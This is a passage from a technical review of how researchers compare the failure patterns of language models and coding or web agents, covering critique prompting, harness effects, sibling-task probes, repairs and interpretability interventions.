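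Their method, CritICL, uses this similarity by adding critiques of the small models' most typical mistakes to the large model's prompt. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.0% with the critiques and 80.5% with ordinary worked examples. When the researchers shuffled the failure labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the typical mistakes, the model scored 81.6%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on choosing the right mistakes.

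CritICL's gain over the best rival method was smaller. On MATH, taking the most common of five answers scored 83.2%, and CritICL scored 0.8 points higher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). On the other four test sets, the differences between CritICL and the best rival could be due to chance. CritICL's main advantage is that it needs one answer per question instead of five.

Critiques from the other family also helped. Averaged over three test sets, Qwen2.5-72B gained 2.8 points from the mistakes of small Qwen models and 1.5 from those of small Llamas. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.9 points from its own family and 1.6 from Qwen. A little over half of the benefit remained across families, even though the profiles were about three times as far apart.

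This practical success only modestly supports a common cause, because a reminder to check the signs in an equation can help any model that drops minus signs, whatever the reason. The similarity within families is better evidence, and it suggests that related models have inherited something in common. Wu and colleagues offer architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into units) or training as plausible explanations, but leave the causal test to future work.

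### A ladder of evidence

Stronger claims about mechanism need evidence that rules out the other explanations. From weakest to strongest:

1. **A replicated divergence in failure composition.** The difference appears again in new samples, is larger than the noise floor, and does not come from failure rates.
2. **Matched tasks.** Both models attempt the same tasks with the same tools and limits, and researchers compare the failures on tasks that both models fail. This removes differences in w(t).
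3. **A changed trigger.** Researchers add or remove the suspected cause and check whether the failure comes and goes with it.
4. **A targeted repair.** They make a change that should help only if the explanation is right.
5. **An internal intervention.** They alter the process inside the model and see whether the failure changes.

Only the last three can separate shared mechanisms from opposed ones, or from mechanisms that are simply unrelated:

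| Test | Shared | Unrelated | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trigger | Both models fail more | One fails more | One fails more, the other less |
| Apply the repair | Both improve | One improves | One improves, the other gets worse |
| Alter the internal process | Both change in the same way | One changes | They change in opposite ways |

A single result of this kind can still mislead, because a repair can have side effects unrelated to the failure it targets. The search check that Zhang and colleagues tried helped one model slightly and made another worse. This fits the "opposed" column, but the harm to the second model may have been such a side effect.

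### Matched tasks and the harness

Comparing how agents fail requires matching their harnesses as well as their tasks. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and determines when a run ends. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three coding models in six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. It sorted the 1,100 failed runs into five categories, one of which covers loops and exhausted budgets.

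That category accounted for 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in the SWE-agent harness, 32% in OpenHands and 3% in Agentless (the last figure is calculated from the published totals). Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of about four calls, which leaves it little chance to loop. These shares imply a JSD of at least 0.76 bits between Qwen in SWE-agent and Qwen in Agentless. GLM-4.7-Flash's share in SWE-agent was 35%, which implies a JSD of at least 0.32 bits between the two models in that harness.

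The profile therefore describes a model and harness together. Part of the difference may still come from the tasks, because Qwen failed 78 of them in SWE-agent and 61 in Agentless. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so the study can't show how much a profile would change on a second run.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Huang and colleagues' system, ProbeAgent, comes close to the third step of the ladder. They used it on 22 configurations of 15 models and seven harnesses, starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks.

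ProbeAgent first builds a new test from a benchmark task. Two automatic checks confirm that a reference solution passes the test and that doing nothing fails it. A separate language model then reviews the test for missing instructions and for shortcuts that would earn credit without the work. This review rejected 638 candidate tests that had passed the automatic checks. Without it, flaws in those tests could easily have been mistaken for flaws in the agent.

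When an agent fails, a language model explains which action was wrong or missing, where this happened, what triggered it and how to correct it. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result to a file.

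The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the error recurs. ProbeAgent attributes the failure to the agent's behaviour if at least three siblings were tested and the error recurred in at least two thirds of them. If the error recurs in none of them, ProbeAgent classes the failure as specific to the task.

Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage, and 25 of those had fewer than three siblings. The other 94 came out as follows:

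| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 | 21% |
| Recurred in fewer | 26 | 28% |
| Never recurred | 48 | 51% |

Half of these explanations failed to predict what the same agent would do next, even though all were written with the full record of the run available. An explanation that never recurs could still be right about the original run, but this result is a good reason to distrust causes that researchers infer from reading failed runs, including those that some failure profiles use as categories.

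The two-thirds rule is also more lenient than it sounds. ProbeAgent normally gives the agent three attempts at each task, and a sibling counts if the error recurs in any of them. An error that occurs at random in 30% of attempts, whatever the task, would appear in about 66% of siblings. With three siblings, it would meet the rule about 73% of the time. Because every sibling keeps the suspected trigger, the test can't show that the trigger matters. Researchers would need matching tasks without the trigger to show that.

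ProbeAgent sorted its 1,244 failures by cause into 565 groups and produced a distinguishing description for 536 of them. Two human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions they checked and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. However, 361 groups contained only one failure.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeAgent's groups with eight fixed categories on 961 of the failures. The "incomplete" category held 264 failures, which ProbeAgent had spread over 163 groups. With the eight categories, the median JSD between two configurations was 0.21. With ProbeAgent's groups, the JSD would be at its maximum for 160 of the 190 pairs of configurations, because those pairs had no group in common. These maximum values wouldn't show that the agents have entirely different mechanisms, because most groups are too small to be shared and ProbeAgent builds different tests for different agents.

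A recurring error is also weak evidence about what happens inside a model, because it can have a different cause in each task, and some of those causes may lie in the harness. Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of its attempts in one harness and in 12–13% in three others. An agent that repeatedly fails to deliver a file may be running out of time.

### What a repair can show

A failed repair can rule out an explanation for why agents fail. In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi and colleagues raised the step limit from 30 to 50 for six of the agents, and success rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. EuroLLM-9B gained 1.1 points, although more than half of its runs had reached the original limit. The agents mostly spent the extra steps rereading files and making unproductive edits, so the limit did not cause most of the failures in runs that reached it.

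A successful repair is harder to interpret, because it may work around the cause, as CritICL's reminders could. Researchers can make the test stricter by predicting which failures will disappear and which will remain. Zhao and colleagues suggest repairs based on their profiles, such as better progress monitoring for models that loop, but call these priorities to investigate, "not verified remedies".

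### Looking inside the model

Similar behaviour can come from different internal processes. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three language models from one family that could all name a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy. They replaced the output of selected attention heads, components that move information between words, with the output from a different prompt. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three.

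Two models with different numbers of heads may still use the same algorithm, since three heads in one could share the work that two do in the other. In a cleaner example, He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input after a fixed delay, so no number of tests on those inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

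These examples concern correct answers, but *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast in failures. It reworded questions without changing their meaning and, when a model's answer changed, copied internal activity from the run with the original wording into the run with the new wording. This restored the original answer in 71.7% of cases for Llama-3-8B, 5.0% for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. A failure profile could put all of these cases in one category, "changed its answer after rewording". The low rates for Mistral and Qwen are less informative than Llama's high one because they show where this intervention failed but not what would work.

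Interventions are harder to interpret in realistic agents. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a Qwen2.5-7B web agent. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent tried to use a button or search box that did not exist on the page. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted this error. Steering the model along it corrected 85% of the invented actions but also spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all actions, the error rate would fall to about 10%.

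But much of the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the list of available actions, so the direction was tied to the format as well as to the error. When they instead adjusted groups of the model's components, the best setting fixed only 8.9% of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they can detect and steer the agent's decision but only partly explain it.

A single model may use more than one mechanism for the same kind of task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task, in several variants of the same task. A circuit found with one variant often failed on another. Two models could therefore share a mechanism on some variants and differ on others.

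An internal explanation also has to account for both failures and successes. Zhang and Geng (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that many circuits closely reproduced a model's correct answers but missed most of its errors. They propose checking whether a circuit gives the same wrong answers as the full model, a test they consider necessary but not sufficient. To support a claim that two models share a mechanism of failure, an explanation would have to pass this test in both.
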